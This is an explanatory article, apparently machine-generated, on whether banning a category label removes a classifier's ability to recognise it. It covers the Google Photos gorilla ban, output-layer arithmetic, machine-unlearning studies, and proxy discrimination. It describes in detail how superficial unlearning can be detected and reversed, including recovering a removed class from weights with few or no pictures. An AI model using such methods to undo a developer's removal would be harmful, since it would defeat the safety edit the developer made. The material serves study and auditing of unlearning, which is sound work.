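# Does banning a category label remove a classifier's ability to recognise the category?

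## What it means to ban a category in a classifier

A classifier is a system that learns from labelled examples to assign new inputs to one or more named categories. Photo apps use classifiers to tag pictures, banks use them to sort applicants, and online platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Sometimes a company or a legislator decides that a classifier must stop using a category. The easiest thing to remove is the category label, the name that the classifier can output. Depending on how the ban works, the classifier may still be able to tell members of the category from everything else.

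### Google Photos and the gorilla label

The best-known ban of this sort dates from June 2015, the month after Google released Google Photos, an app that groups a user's pictures by what they show. Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas", and posted the result on Twitter. Google apologised, and Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, promised longer-term work on the words the app applies to people and on its recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. In the meantime Google removed the gorilla label from the app's database, a step that Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) took to be temporary.

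The ban was still in force in 2018, when the magazine Wired ran more than 40,000 images, many of them of animals, through the app. The app found a wide range of species, but according to Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it*, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" still worked. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three terms later. Some searches for people also gave wrong results. For example, "African American" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned people in black-and-white photographs. Other Google products still recognised gorillas at the time, so the company had not lost the ability to do so.

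The New York Times ran a much smaller test in 2023, with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. Forty-four images are weak evidence on their own, but a Google spokesman said that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The app had found baboons and orangutans in 2018, so the ban had expanded since then.

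Apple's photo app had the same gap for most primates. Searching it for "gorilla" found only photos containing the printed word, such as an image of Gorilla Tape. In a 2019 forum post, *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, an iPhone owner had already reported that searching for "monkey" found nothing, but searching for "animals" brought up every animal in the library, including monkeys.

By 2026 Google Photos had an optional search feature built on Gemini, Google's large language model, and a classic search for everyone who did not opt in, according to Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. It is unclear whether the ban on apes survives in either. Users have complained that the new feature performs poorly and returns inaccurate results, according to Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026), so its failure to find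 a gorilla would not by itself point to a ban. There is better evidence of a newer block on cannabis searches. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relayed a Reddit user's report that "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either search, while "hemp" returned the expected pictures of cannabis flower. That is one person's account, and Google had not replied when the article appeared.

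All these tests record whether a typed word brings up pictures. Several arrangements inside Google could produce an empty result, and journalists who covered the gorilla case described different ones. Android Authority reported in 2015 that Google removed the label from a database. A New York Magazine piece in the AI Incident Database (2018) said that Google blocked whatever the algorithm identified as a gorilla from getting a tag, which would mean that the model still identified gorillas and a later step discarded the result. PetaPixel wrote that Google had stopped the algorithm from identifying gorillas altogether. These changes would leave the model in very different states, and nobody outside Google has examined it. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, had the same problem explaining the original error. Unbalanced training data,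 prejudiced tagging or the way engineers tuned the model could have caused it, and there is no way to tell which without an independent audit.

### How an image classifier is built

A digital photo reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. A feature is a measurable property of the input that helps to tell categories apart. In a table of loan applicants, developers supply the features themselves, as columns for income or age, but an image network learns its own, typically edges and patches of colour in the early layers and textures and shapes in later ones. The representation is the list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, that the network computes just before its last layer.

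The last layer, or output layer, turns the representation into one score for each label. It holds one row of weights per label, and the arithmetic is short:

```
score of label k:        z_k = w_k · h + b_k
probability of label k:  p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)]
```

In these formulas, h is the representation, w_k is the row of weights for label k, b_k is a constant, and K is the number of labels. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, a toy network could have three labels, "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "dog", with rows (1, 1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1) and every constant at zero. If a photo of a gorilla has the representation (3, 2, 0), the scores are 5, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%.

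When a photo app needs several tags for one picture, developers usually convert each score z_k to a probability separately, as 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)), and show every label whose probability passes a threshold.

Google's *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes the photo-search classifier that the company launched two years before the gorilla incident. The team started with about 2,000 labels, trained on 5,000 images for each, and kept only the 1,100 most precise for the launch. Dropping a label that performed badly was therefore ordinary product work at Google before 2015. Each label identified a thing rather than a word, so the animal and the car maker named "jaguar" had separate labels.

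Rosenberg remarked on how well the last layer did, given how simple it is. A row of weights can define only one flat boundary through the space of representations, with the label on one side and everything else on the other. Yet a single row for "car" recognised both the outsides and interiors of cars, which look nothing alike. The earlier layers had probably already moved both kinds of picture to the same side of the boundary. Most of the recognition happens in those layers, before the row for the label is applied.

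This division of labour lets researchers test what information a network still holds. They freeze the network, collect its representations of pictures that do and do not belong to a category, and train one new row of weights, called a linear probe, to separate the two groups. If the probe sorts pictures that were not in its training set with high accuracy, the category is readable from the representation, whether or not the network has a label for it. If the probe does no better than guessing, the result is less conclusive, because a more complicated classifier might succeed. With enough labelled examples of its own, a probe can sometimes separate categories even on top of a network with random weights, so a fair test also reports how the probe does there.

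### Four kinds of ban

The simplest way to ban a category is to delete its output label. The developer either removes the label's row of weights or keeps the row and discards its score. In the toy network, deleting "gorilla" leaves scores of 3 and 0, so the network labels the photo a chimpanzee with a probability of about 95%. The photo's representation is still (3, 2, 0). In an app that scores each label separately, the other scores stay the same and the photo loses a tag.

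If a network mistakenly places a photo of a person close to the apes, deleting the gorilla row doesn't move the photo, and the network may give it a neighbouring label instead. This could be why Google's ban spread from gorillas to chimpanzees and monkeys and later to the other apes, although Google has only ever given its general reason about benefit and harm. The same process may have occurred in Kayser-Bril's tests of Google Vision, a labelling service separate from Google Photos. The service gave the label "Mammals", which looks harmless and had not been banned, to an image of dark-skinned cartoon characters but not to a version with lighter skin.

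Google has also used a milder remedy than deleting a label. AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's article, showed in 2020 that a Google system labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun" and the same hand with a light-coloured overlay as "tool". Google kept the "gun" label but now displays it only when the system is highly certain. For users, deleting a label has the same effect as setting a threshold that no score can reach.

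A developer can instead withhold an input attribute. This is the usual ban in lending or hiring, where the data come as a table and someone deletes the column for sex or ethnic origin before the classifier sees it. The remaining columns may include proxies, which are permitted features, or combinations of features, that carry information about the banned attribute or category. A home address is a proxy for ethnic origin in a city with segregated neighbourhoods, and several weak proxies together can reveal more than any one of them. This kind of ban is hard to apply to photographs, because they have no column for skin colour or species, and removing the pixels that carry the unwanted information would remove other information too.

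A more thorough method is to remove the category's training examples. The developer takes every picture labelled "gorilla" out of the data and trains the network from the beginning, so that it never has a row for gorillas and those pictures don't shape its earlier layers. The network may still learn to distinguish gorillas. Filtering by label misses a gorilla in the background of a picture tagged "zoo", and the features that a network learns in order to separate chimpanzees from bears, such as fur, face shape and posture, may separate gorillas from both even if the data contains no gorillas. Because retraining a large network is expensive, researchers have also looked for unlearning methods, which alter a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples or a whole class had not been in its training data.

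The last kind of ban acts on text outside the network. Many online services screen messages and images with a list of words or with a guard model, which checks content against a list of forbidden categories. An operator can remove a category from the guard model's policy, after which the filter should stop flagging it, or add a word to a blocklist, after which the product refuses requests that contain the word. Neither edit changes any weights. The cannabis searches look like the result of a blocklist, which stops only the words on it. If Google had instead removed cannabis from the labels that its system attaches to pictures, "hemp" should have failed along with "weed", unless the pictures also had a separate label for hemp.

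### The label and the capability

Each of these bans can remove the label without removing the capability, which is the ability to tell members of a category from non-members, under any name or none. People disagree about whether a ban has removed the capability partly because they have different tests in mind, so it helps to say how much more work the system would need to recognise the category.

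A capability is usable at once if the system, as delivered, still separates the category from other things. A user then needs only the right request, as with "hemp". Apple's "animals" search nearly qualifies, but it returned the monkeys mixed in with every other animal, so the user had to pick them out.

The ability to recognise the category is usable after a small change if someone with access to the model can restore it without changing the earlier layers. If the developer only discards the gorilla score, the change may be one line of code. If the developer has deleted the row, that person has to train a new one on the frozen representation, which is the same as fitting a linear probe and may need few labelled pictures.

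In the remaining case, the network can recognise the category again only after new training that changes its earlier layers. Almost any large image network could learn almost any visible category this way, so a network's relearning gorillas is weak evidence that it had kept the ability. It is more informative to measure how many examples and how much computation it needs, compared with a similar network that never trained on the category.

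By this measure, the Google Photos tests show only whether the category was immediately usable. In 2018 and 2023, users could not find gorillas by searching for them in the app. The app's model may have kept a working gorilla row behind a filter, or a representation from which a new row could be trained in minutes, or neither, and searching the app cannot show which. To find out, researchers need a network whose layers they can inspect and from which they delete a class themselves.

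## Deleting the output label

To delete the label "gorilla", a developer removes one row of weights and one constant from the output layer. The earlier layers use neither, so they still compute the same representation of every photo. The scores for the other labels also stay the same, because each is computed from that representation and the label's own row and constant.

If the network turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one, those probabilities do change. Suppose that a network gives a photo of a gorilla the probabilities gorilla 0.90, chimpanzee 0.07, orangutan 0.02 and person 0.01 (the numbers are invented). Once the gorilla label goes, the other three have to share the whole, and each grows by the same factor:

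```
new p_j = p_j / (1 − p_gorilla)

chimpanzee   0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70
orangutan    0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20
person       0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10
```

The network now labels the gorilla photo a chimpanzee, but with unusual probabilities for a chimpanzee. A photo of a real chimpanzee might have started at chimpanzee 0.90, gorilla 0.06, orangutan 0.03 and person 0.01. Deleting the gorilla label changes these to chimpanzee 0.96, orangutan 0.03 and person 0.01. Anyone who can see the probabilities could pick out many of the gorillas with a rule such as "chimpanzee below 0.80 and orangutan above 0.10". The rule would also catch blurred chimpanzees and other difficult pictures, so it is a rough substitute for the label.

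Real networks can show a similar pattern. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, examined networks that had stopped naming one of their ten classes. The networks assigned an average probability of 0.26 to the names they chose for pictures from the missing class, compared with 0.96 for pictures they named correctly. The removal method, Bad Teacher, probably exaggerates this difference because it trains the network to copy an untrained network on pictures of the unwanted class, which pushes their probabilities towards an even spread. Simply deleting the label might produce a smaller difference.

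The remaining scores can also fail to distinguish gorillas from chimpanzees at all. In the toy network from the previous section, the chimpanzee row is (1, 0, −1) and the dog row is (0, 0, 1), so only the deleted gorilla row used the second number in the representation. After the deletion, a gorilla at (3, 2, 0) and a chimpanzee at (3, −1, 0) both score 3 for chimpanzee and 0 for dog, and no rule applied to the scores could separate them. Their representations still differ, though, and a new row that uses the second number would separate them.

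### Switching a label off with one number

A developer can get the effect of deleting a label without removing anything. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) lowered the constant added to one class's score by 15 and changed nothing else in the network. This divides the odds of that label by about 3.3 million, so the network almost never outputs it. They tested the edit on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Accuracy on the chosen class fell from 93.20% to 0, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 95.53% to 96.14%, because their pictures could no longer get that label by mistake. The edit also worked on collections with 100 and 200 classes.

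Zheng and colleagues intended this as a warning about how researchers evaluate unlearning. Editing a single number is enough to pass the usual tests, which check whether the network has stopped naming the unwanted class, whether it still names the others correctly, and how long the procedure took.

The edit does leave a mark. The lowered constant stands far below the others, so anyone with the weights can see which class the developer suppressed. A low constant doesn't prove that someone used this shortcut, however, because ordinary training produces one as well. Each training picture changes the constants as follows, where η is a small step size:

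```
correct label:       b_k goes up by    η (1 − p_k)
every other label:   b_k goes down by  η p_k
```

If a class never appears as the correct answer, every training picture lowers its constant. Zheng and colleagues found low constants for three classes in a network they had retrained without those classes. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) also reports negative constants after several existing unlearning methods, and concludes that part of the apparent forgetting comes from the output layer.

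Zheng and colleagues also propose two training procedures that keep the constant within the normal range and change the rows of weights instead. These make it harder to see which class is missing, but both freeze the earlier layers, so the class's pictures keep the same representations.

The idea that naive deletion leaks information is several years old. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) proposed a linear clean-up step that takes little compute, for classifiers that must drop a whole class. They found that it resisted an adversary better than naive deletion.

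### What a probe finds after unlearning

Deleting only the output label will not change how well a linear probe does. The result is less obvious for unlearning methods, which usually adjust weights throughout the network and are supposed to remove more than a label.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested seven of these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They trained a network on all the classes, chose one or more to remove, applied a method, and repeated this for five to ten choices of class. They measured accuracy on the forgotten class both from the network's own output and with a linear probe, which they trained on the frozen network's representations of all the training pictures, including correctly labelled pictures of the forgotten class.

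The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten. It leaves out the seventh method, which continues training on the other nine classes.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy on the forgotten class, own output | Accuracy on the forgotten class, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| SalUn | Trains on forgotten pictures with wrong labels, changing only the weights that matter most for those pictures | 0% | 92.57% |
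| Random-label | Trains on forgotten pictures with wrong labels | 0% | 92.49% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with specially made noise, then repairs the network on the other classes | 0.48% | 85.29% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to match the original on the other classes and to differ from it on the forgotten one | 0% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the error on the forgotten class while lowering it on the others | 0% | 67.09% |
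| SVD | Suppresses the parts of the weights specific to the class, without training | 0% | 61.80% |

All six methods succeeded by the usual standard, since the network almost never named the class. But after SalUn or random-label training, the probe recognised the class nearly as well as it had in the original network. Its accuracy fell by about one and a half points, which is less than the typical variation between forgotten classes. The methods at the bottom of the table did remove something from the representation, but they also lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by one or two points. On CIFAR-100, where the original network scored lower, the probe reached 77.80% after SalUn, up from 75.00% before.

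Gao and colleagues also followed random-label training step by step as it removed the airplane class. The network's own accuracy on airplanes dropped to almost zero within the first few steps, but the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

The capability is no longer usable at once, but it is usable after a small change, which is to fit a new row. Gao and colleagues, however, used thousands of labelled pictures to fit theirs. A probe also scores well above zero on a network retrained without the class, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone how much of the ability came from the deleted class's own pictures.

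### Why changing the output layer is enough

If most of the forgetting happens in the output layer, a method that can change only that layer should do just as well. Gao and colleagues reran the same methods with the earlier layers frozen. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, all seven methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less. Six of them also had higher accuracy on the remaining classes than when they could change the whole network. The exception was continued training on the other nine classes, but the full-network version of that method still classified 47.67% of the forgotten class correctly. Results were less consistent with ten CIFAR-100 classes forgotten. SalUn left 4.18% accuracy on those classes when restricted to the output layer, compared with 0.06% when it could change the whole network, and SVD left accuracy above 50% in both versions.

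Their explanation relies on neural collapse, a regular arrangement that representations form late in training, when a network makes almost no errors on its training pictures. The representations of each class's pictures cluster tightly around their average, the class mean, and the class means spread as far apart as possible. Each label's row of weights comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, so the label with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean.

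Gao and colleagues worked out what happens to the rows of a fully collapsed network if unlearning raises the error on one class, k, and the class means stay where they are. The best rows for that objective are:

```
forgotten class k:    w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k
each other class i:   w_i is proportional to  α μ_i + β μ_k
```

Here μ is a class mean, and α, β and γ are numbers between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row turns to point directly away from that class's mean, while the other rows tilt slightly towards it.

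In an invented example with three classes, the gorilla mean is at (0, 1), the chimpanzee mean is at (−0.87, −0.5) and the dog mean is at (0.87, −0.5), and each row equals its class's mean. A typical gorilla photo sits at (0, 1) and scores 1 for gorilla and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting γ = 0.2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 changes the gorilla score to −0.8 and the other two to −0.2, so gorilla goes from the highest score to the lowest. The photo is still at (0, 1), as far from the chimpanzees and dogs as before. Reversing the sign of the gorilla row would raise its score to 0.8 and restore the label without any pictures.

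Real networks collapse only approximately, and most unlearning methods also change the earlier layers, but the measurements still fit this account. After unlearning, the rows of the remaining classes stayed closely aligned with their means, while the forgotten class's row moved away from its mean. The forgotten class's pictures also stayed clustered together. When Gao and colleagues ignored the rows and gave each picture the label of the nearest class mean, accuracy on the forgotten class after SalUn was 93.70%, almost exactly the original figure.

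A network can also stop naming a class while its output layer stays fixed. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a test that froze the output layer and the last block of layers before it, so that only the earlier layers could change. The network still stopped naming the class, and a probe could still recover it. The network's representations of the pictures presumably shifted so that the old row no longer matched them but a new row could. The same paper casts doubt on whether SalUn locates the weights responsible for a class. The weights it selected for one class overlapped about as much with those it selected for other classes. This may be why SalUn and plain random-label training gave nearly identical results in the table.

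*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) also provides direct evidence that recognition takes place before the output layer. It isolates internal features specific to one class and switches them off in the inner layers. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy on that class by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. Deleting the class's output row does not switch these features off.

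### Forcing the change into the earlier layers

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that stops the output layer from turning a row round. At the start of each pass through the data, they set each class's row to the class mean, centred and rescaled. They then freeze the rows and let the unlearning method change only the earlier layers. The forgotten class's row therefore keeps pointing towards that class's pictures, and the network can lose the label only if those pictures stop forming a separate group.

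This makes unlearning much harder. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, the network trained using SalUn with the remedy still predicted the class 78.07% of the time, and the probe's accuracy fell only from 92.57% to 84.68%. With NegGrad+, the network predicted the class 54.50% of the time, and the probe's accuracy rose slightly. UNSIR worked best, cutting the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class from 85.29% to 31.16%. The network then predicted that class 12.91% of the time, and its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the remedy cut the probe's accuracy after random-label training from 58.00% to 32.80% and lowered accuracy on the remaining classes by about three and a half points.

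Gao and colleagues say that a probe consistently recovers less of the class after the remedied methods than after retraining without the class, but on CIFAR-10 this is false for both SalUn and random-label training. The remedy alone is an incomplete ban, because a product that still names gorillas 13% of the time has not stopped using the label. A developer could then delete the label's row, which would bring the output to zero without restoring whatever the training had removed from the representation. Another option is linear erasure, which edits the representation itself so that no linear probe can read the category.

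### Comparing with networks that never saw the class

The natural baseline for a probe's accuracy is a network trained from the beginning without the class. Because training is partly random, two such networks will also differ from each other. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten of them on CIFAR-10 without one class, measured how much they varied, and checked whether networks treated with seven unlearning methods fell within that range. They compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 if two networks arrange the same pictures in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements have little in common.

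On pictures of the forgotten class, the networks trained without it scored about 0.80 against one another. The original network, which had trained on the class, scored 0.580 against them. An ideal unlearning method would raise that score to about 0.80. POUR-D came closest, at 0.630. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forgotten class, reached 0.603, only slightly above the original. SCRUB lowered the score to 0.517 and Amnesiac to 0.087, although both networks had stopped naming the class entirely.

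Yong and colleagues also tried to bring the class back, because a class with an unusual representation isn't necessarily easy to recover. They trained each network further on five pictures of the class and counted the passes through those pictures until the network named 90% of unseen examples correctly. The table shows the results, along with a linear probe's accuracy in a separate test.

| Network | Runs that recovered the class | Passes needed | Accuracy left on the other classes | Linear probe on the forgotten class |
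|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% | 45.14% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% | 70.24% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% | 70.24% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% | 46.02% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | none | none | 74.68% |

The evidence for SSD and POUR-D suggests that the networks retained information about the class. The class came back in fewer passes than in networks that had never trained on it, with less damage to the other classes, and a probe identified it more easily. SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of this, because the network had lost the other nine classes by then. The results for Amnesiac are mixed. A probe with plenty of labelled pictures identified the forgotten class well, but five pictures never brought it back. A representation can therefore retain a category that takes many examples to recover.

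Results for the same method also depend on the settings used to run it. UNSIR left only 27.55% accuracy on the other classes in Yong and colleagues' experiment, but 91.84% in Gao and colleagues' experiment on the same image collection. A probe on SCRUB's network gave 74.79% in one study and 46.02% in the other. Both studies used small images and, by current standards, small networks. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither language models nor full-size image collections.

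### Bringing a class back without its pictures

All of these tests use pictures of the forgotten class. Dehghani and colleagues asked whether someone who has only the altered network, and knows which class is missing, could restore it without any pictures at all. Their procedure works on representations directly:

1. Draw a large number of random points in the space of representations, and let the output layer assign each one to a remaining class.
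2. For each remaining class, keep the points with the highest probabilities and label them as that class.
3. Keep the points with the lowest probabilities as well, and label them all as the forgotten class.
4. Train the output layer on these points, with the earlier layers frozen.

They applied this to ten unlearning methods and, as a control, to networks trained without the class. They also ran an earlier attack by Ha, Park and Yoon, which rebuilds the missing row from five real pictures. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten choices of forgotten class.

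| Network | Names the class after unlearning | After five real pictures | After random points | Accuracy on other classes, before and after random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 0% | 10.51% | 32.72% | 95.19%, 92.42% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.01% | 1.80% | 23.07% | 88.56%, 86.32% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 1.39% | 33.18% | 94.30%, 91.05% |
| SalUn | 8.41% | 44.35% | 80.92% | 94.21%, 89.56% |
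| DELETE | 0% | 75.94% | 95.19% | 94.97%, 90.82% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13% | 70.86% | 96.24% | 92.36%, 88.15% |

The most important comparison in this table is with the control row, a network that had never seen the class. The class was no easier to bring back after NegGrad+ or SCRUB than in the control, but it was far easier after SalUn, DELETE or Bad Teacher. A developer who checked only the output after DELETE would have seen 0% for the class, yet five pictures were enough to bring back three quarters of it.

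In the test closest to deleting a label, Dehghani and colleagues replaced the entire horse row with random numbers and repeated the procedure. Accuracy on horses reached 98.80% for Bad Teacher and 95.10% for DELETE, against 48.80% for the control, so restoring the label did not require whatever remained in the original row. The person restoring it did have to know that the missing class was "horse", because the random points have no names.

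Surprisingly, random points work better than real pictures, and the theory for why is weak. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a training step helps if the average of the random points lies in roughly the same direction as the average of the real pictures. But when they measured this agreement in direction, it did not predict which classes recovered. Bad Teacher had slightly negative agreement for all ten classes, yet its recovery was nearly complete.

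A simpler explanation may account for part of it. The procedure teaches the new row to respond wherever none of the other labels fits well. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so any picture in it that fits none of the nine remaining classes must belong to the tenth. The new "horse" label might respond just as readily to a teapot, and a test without teapots would not reveal it. The results with several missing classes are consistent with this. With five classes of CIFAR-100 forgotten, the procedure recovered nothing from DELETE, although the attack with real pictures still got 39%. Random points can locate a region where a class is missing, but they are poor at telling five missing classes apart.

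### What the deletion achieves

Deleting a label does stop the product from using the name. That was what mattered for the harm that led Google to act in 2015, because an app without a gorilla label can't print "gorilla" under a photograph of a person. The deletion takes effect immediately, needs no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy on the other labels. A developer who keeps a copy of the row can easily reverse it, which is useful when the ban is meant to be temporary.

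Deleting an output label stops the app from displaying it but does much less to fix the error behind it. Suppose that a network gives a photo of a person the probabilities gorilla 0.50, chimpanzee 0.30 and person 0.20. Deleting "gorilla" and rescaling the rest gives chimpanzee 0.60 and person 0.40, so the app now labels the person a chimpanzee, which is also insulting. The developer therefore has to keep checking the neighbouring labels.

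The ban's security depends on who can modify the network. Someone using a photo app sees tags and search results but can't add a row to the output layer. The developer's employees can, and so can anyone who downloads published weights. They may need only a few labelled pictures of gorillas to restore the label.

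## Withholding an attribute: how proxies rebuild it

Only someone with access to the weights can restore a deleted output label, but a withheld attribute, such as a deleted column for sex, can return during ordinary training without anyone intending it. Researchers call withholding the attribute "fairness through unawareness", and Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives a simple example of why it fails. A person's name is not usually a protected attribute, but it often reveals gender or ethnicity. An algorithm trained on names can therefore learn any connection in the data between gender and the outcome, even without a gender column.

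### How the weight moves to the proxy

Suppose an insurer predicts a customer's claims for the next year from the customer's address and membership of some group, and a regulator then forbids the insurer to use group membership. The numbers here are invented. Y is the cost of the claims in thousands of dollars. X is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for non-members, and ε is random variation unrelated to X or A.

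```
Y = βX + αA + ε        with β = 0.2 and α = 1
```

Living in the district adds $200 to the expected claims, and belonging to the group adds $1,000. Members make up 75% of the people in the district and 25% of the people elsewhere, so address predicts membership as follows:

```
A = 0.25 + γX + u      with γ = 0.5
```

The last term, u, is the part of A that the address cannot predict. It averages zero both inside and outside the district. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

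```
Y = βX + α(0.25 + γX + u) + ε
  = 0.25α + (β + αγ)X + (αu + ε)
```

The final bracket averages zero at every address, so a model trained on X alone learns the weight β + αγ, which is 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. Removing the group column more than triples the weight on the address. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. With many columns, each column j gets the weight β_j + αγ_j, where γ_j is its weight in the best linear prediction of A from all the remaining columns.

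The table shows what the two models predict for each kind of customer.

| Customer | Prediction with the group column | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Member, in the district | $1,200 | $950 |
| Non-member, in the district | $200 | $950 |
| Member, elsewhere | $1,000 | $250 |
| Non-member, elsewhere | $0 | $250 |

If half the customers live in the district, removing the group column cuts the average gap between members and non-members from $1,100 to $350. The address itself would produce a gap of $100, because more members live in the district. The proxy rebuilds the other $250, a quarter of the $1,000 that the group column contributed. The fraction rebuilt is the square of the correlation between address and group. That correlation is 0.5 here, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would rebuild about four fifths.

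The ban also makes non-members in the district pay $750 more each. Members who live elsewhere save $750 each, three times what members in the district save.

### How weak proxies add up

Few single columns predict a group as well as this district does, but a model can combine many weaker ones. Take nine yes/no features, each of which points to the right group for 65% of people, and suppose that their errors are independent. The chance that a majority of them is right is:

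```
sum over k = 5 to 9 of  C(9, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(9−k)  ≈ 0.83
```

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine features are right. Three such features give about 72%, nine give 83% and twenty-five give about 94%.

A majority vote wastes information by treating a five-to-four split the same as an eight-to-one split. A trained model can use the size of the majority. If the two groups are the same size and eight of the nine features agree, the odds that those eight are right are (0.65 / 0.35)^7, or about 76 to 1. If the features split five to four, the odds that the majority is right are less than 2 to 1. Weak proxies can therefore identify some people almost with certainty while leaving others in doubt.

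Correlated proxies make the vote less accurate than independent ones do. If the nine features are really three features, each recorded three times, the vote is right only 72% of the time, and if all nine are copies of one feature, it is right 65% of the time. Real columns usually fall between independence and duplication. For example, rent, income and the price of nearby houses partly measure the same thing.

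Some features become informative only in combination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language a family speaks at home indicates much more reliably whether the family immigrated when the country is also known. A developer who checks columns one at a time and drops those that correlate strongly with the banned attribute can miss such pairs.

A better check is to train a second classifier to predict the banned attribute from everything that remains. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this for several datasets common in fairness research. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Adult, a table of personal data for predicting income, the other columns predicted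 sex with an AUC of 0.93 and marital status with 0.99. In COMPAS, a table of American defendants for predicting reoffending, the other columns predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69. How much withholding a column can achieve therefore varies a lot between tables, and a developer can measure it beforehand.

### When the attribute comes back

In the insurance example, the address gained the weight αγ, which is zero if either factor is zero. The model therefore recovers the attribute only if the remaining inputs carry information about it (γ) and the training objective rewards using that information (α).

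If the inputs carry no information about the group, for example because members make up the same share of every district, the weight on the address stays at 0.2. The model then spreads the group's cost evenly over everyone, and further training on the same columns cannot recover the attribute. The weight also stays at 0.2 if the address predicts the group well but members and non-members at the same address have the same claims, because the information doesn't help with the training objective. But the information is still in the table, so someone else could train a new model on the same columns to identify members.

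Ceccon and colleagues separated the two conditions in an experiment. They trained classifiers without the protected attribute, after changing some of the disadvantaged group's training labels from the favourable outcome to the unfavourable one. This made the attribute useful for predicting the false labels. They then tested the classifiers on data with the original labels. Among people who truly had the favourable outcome, they measured the gap between the groups, meaning how much more often the classifier predicted that outcome for the advantaged group. The table gives some of the results.

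| Data and withheld attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute from the other inputs | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

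In the X-ray row, the patient's sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the images throughout, but the gap stayed close to zero until the labels made sex useful for prediction. It then grew to 0.48, although the network was never given a label for sex. In COMPAS and Folktables, the false labels did not widen the gap significantly, because the other columns contained too little information for the classifier to identify the group. There, the classifier missed more people in the advantaged group as well. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the columns of Adult most correlated with sex, one by one, the false labels had less and less effect on the gap.

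Whether a classifier can rebuild a withheld attribute also depends on the form of the information. Tschantz gives the example of an attribute that equals the product of two columns. The columns determine it exactly, but an algorithm that can only add up weighted columns cannot express a product. If the table also contains a noisy copy of the product, the simple algorithm will use the copy, while a more powerful one can compute the exact value. Changing the algorithm can therefore make an effective ban ineffective, even if the columns stay the same.

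### Could stand in, or does stand in

People use "proxy" to describe either a correlation in the world, as in "zip code is a proxy for race," or what a particular model does, as in "the credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race." Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier research and broke them into separate relationships, four of which matter most here.

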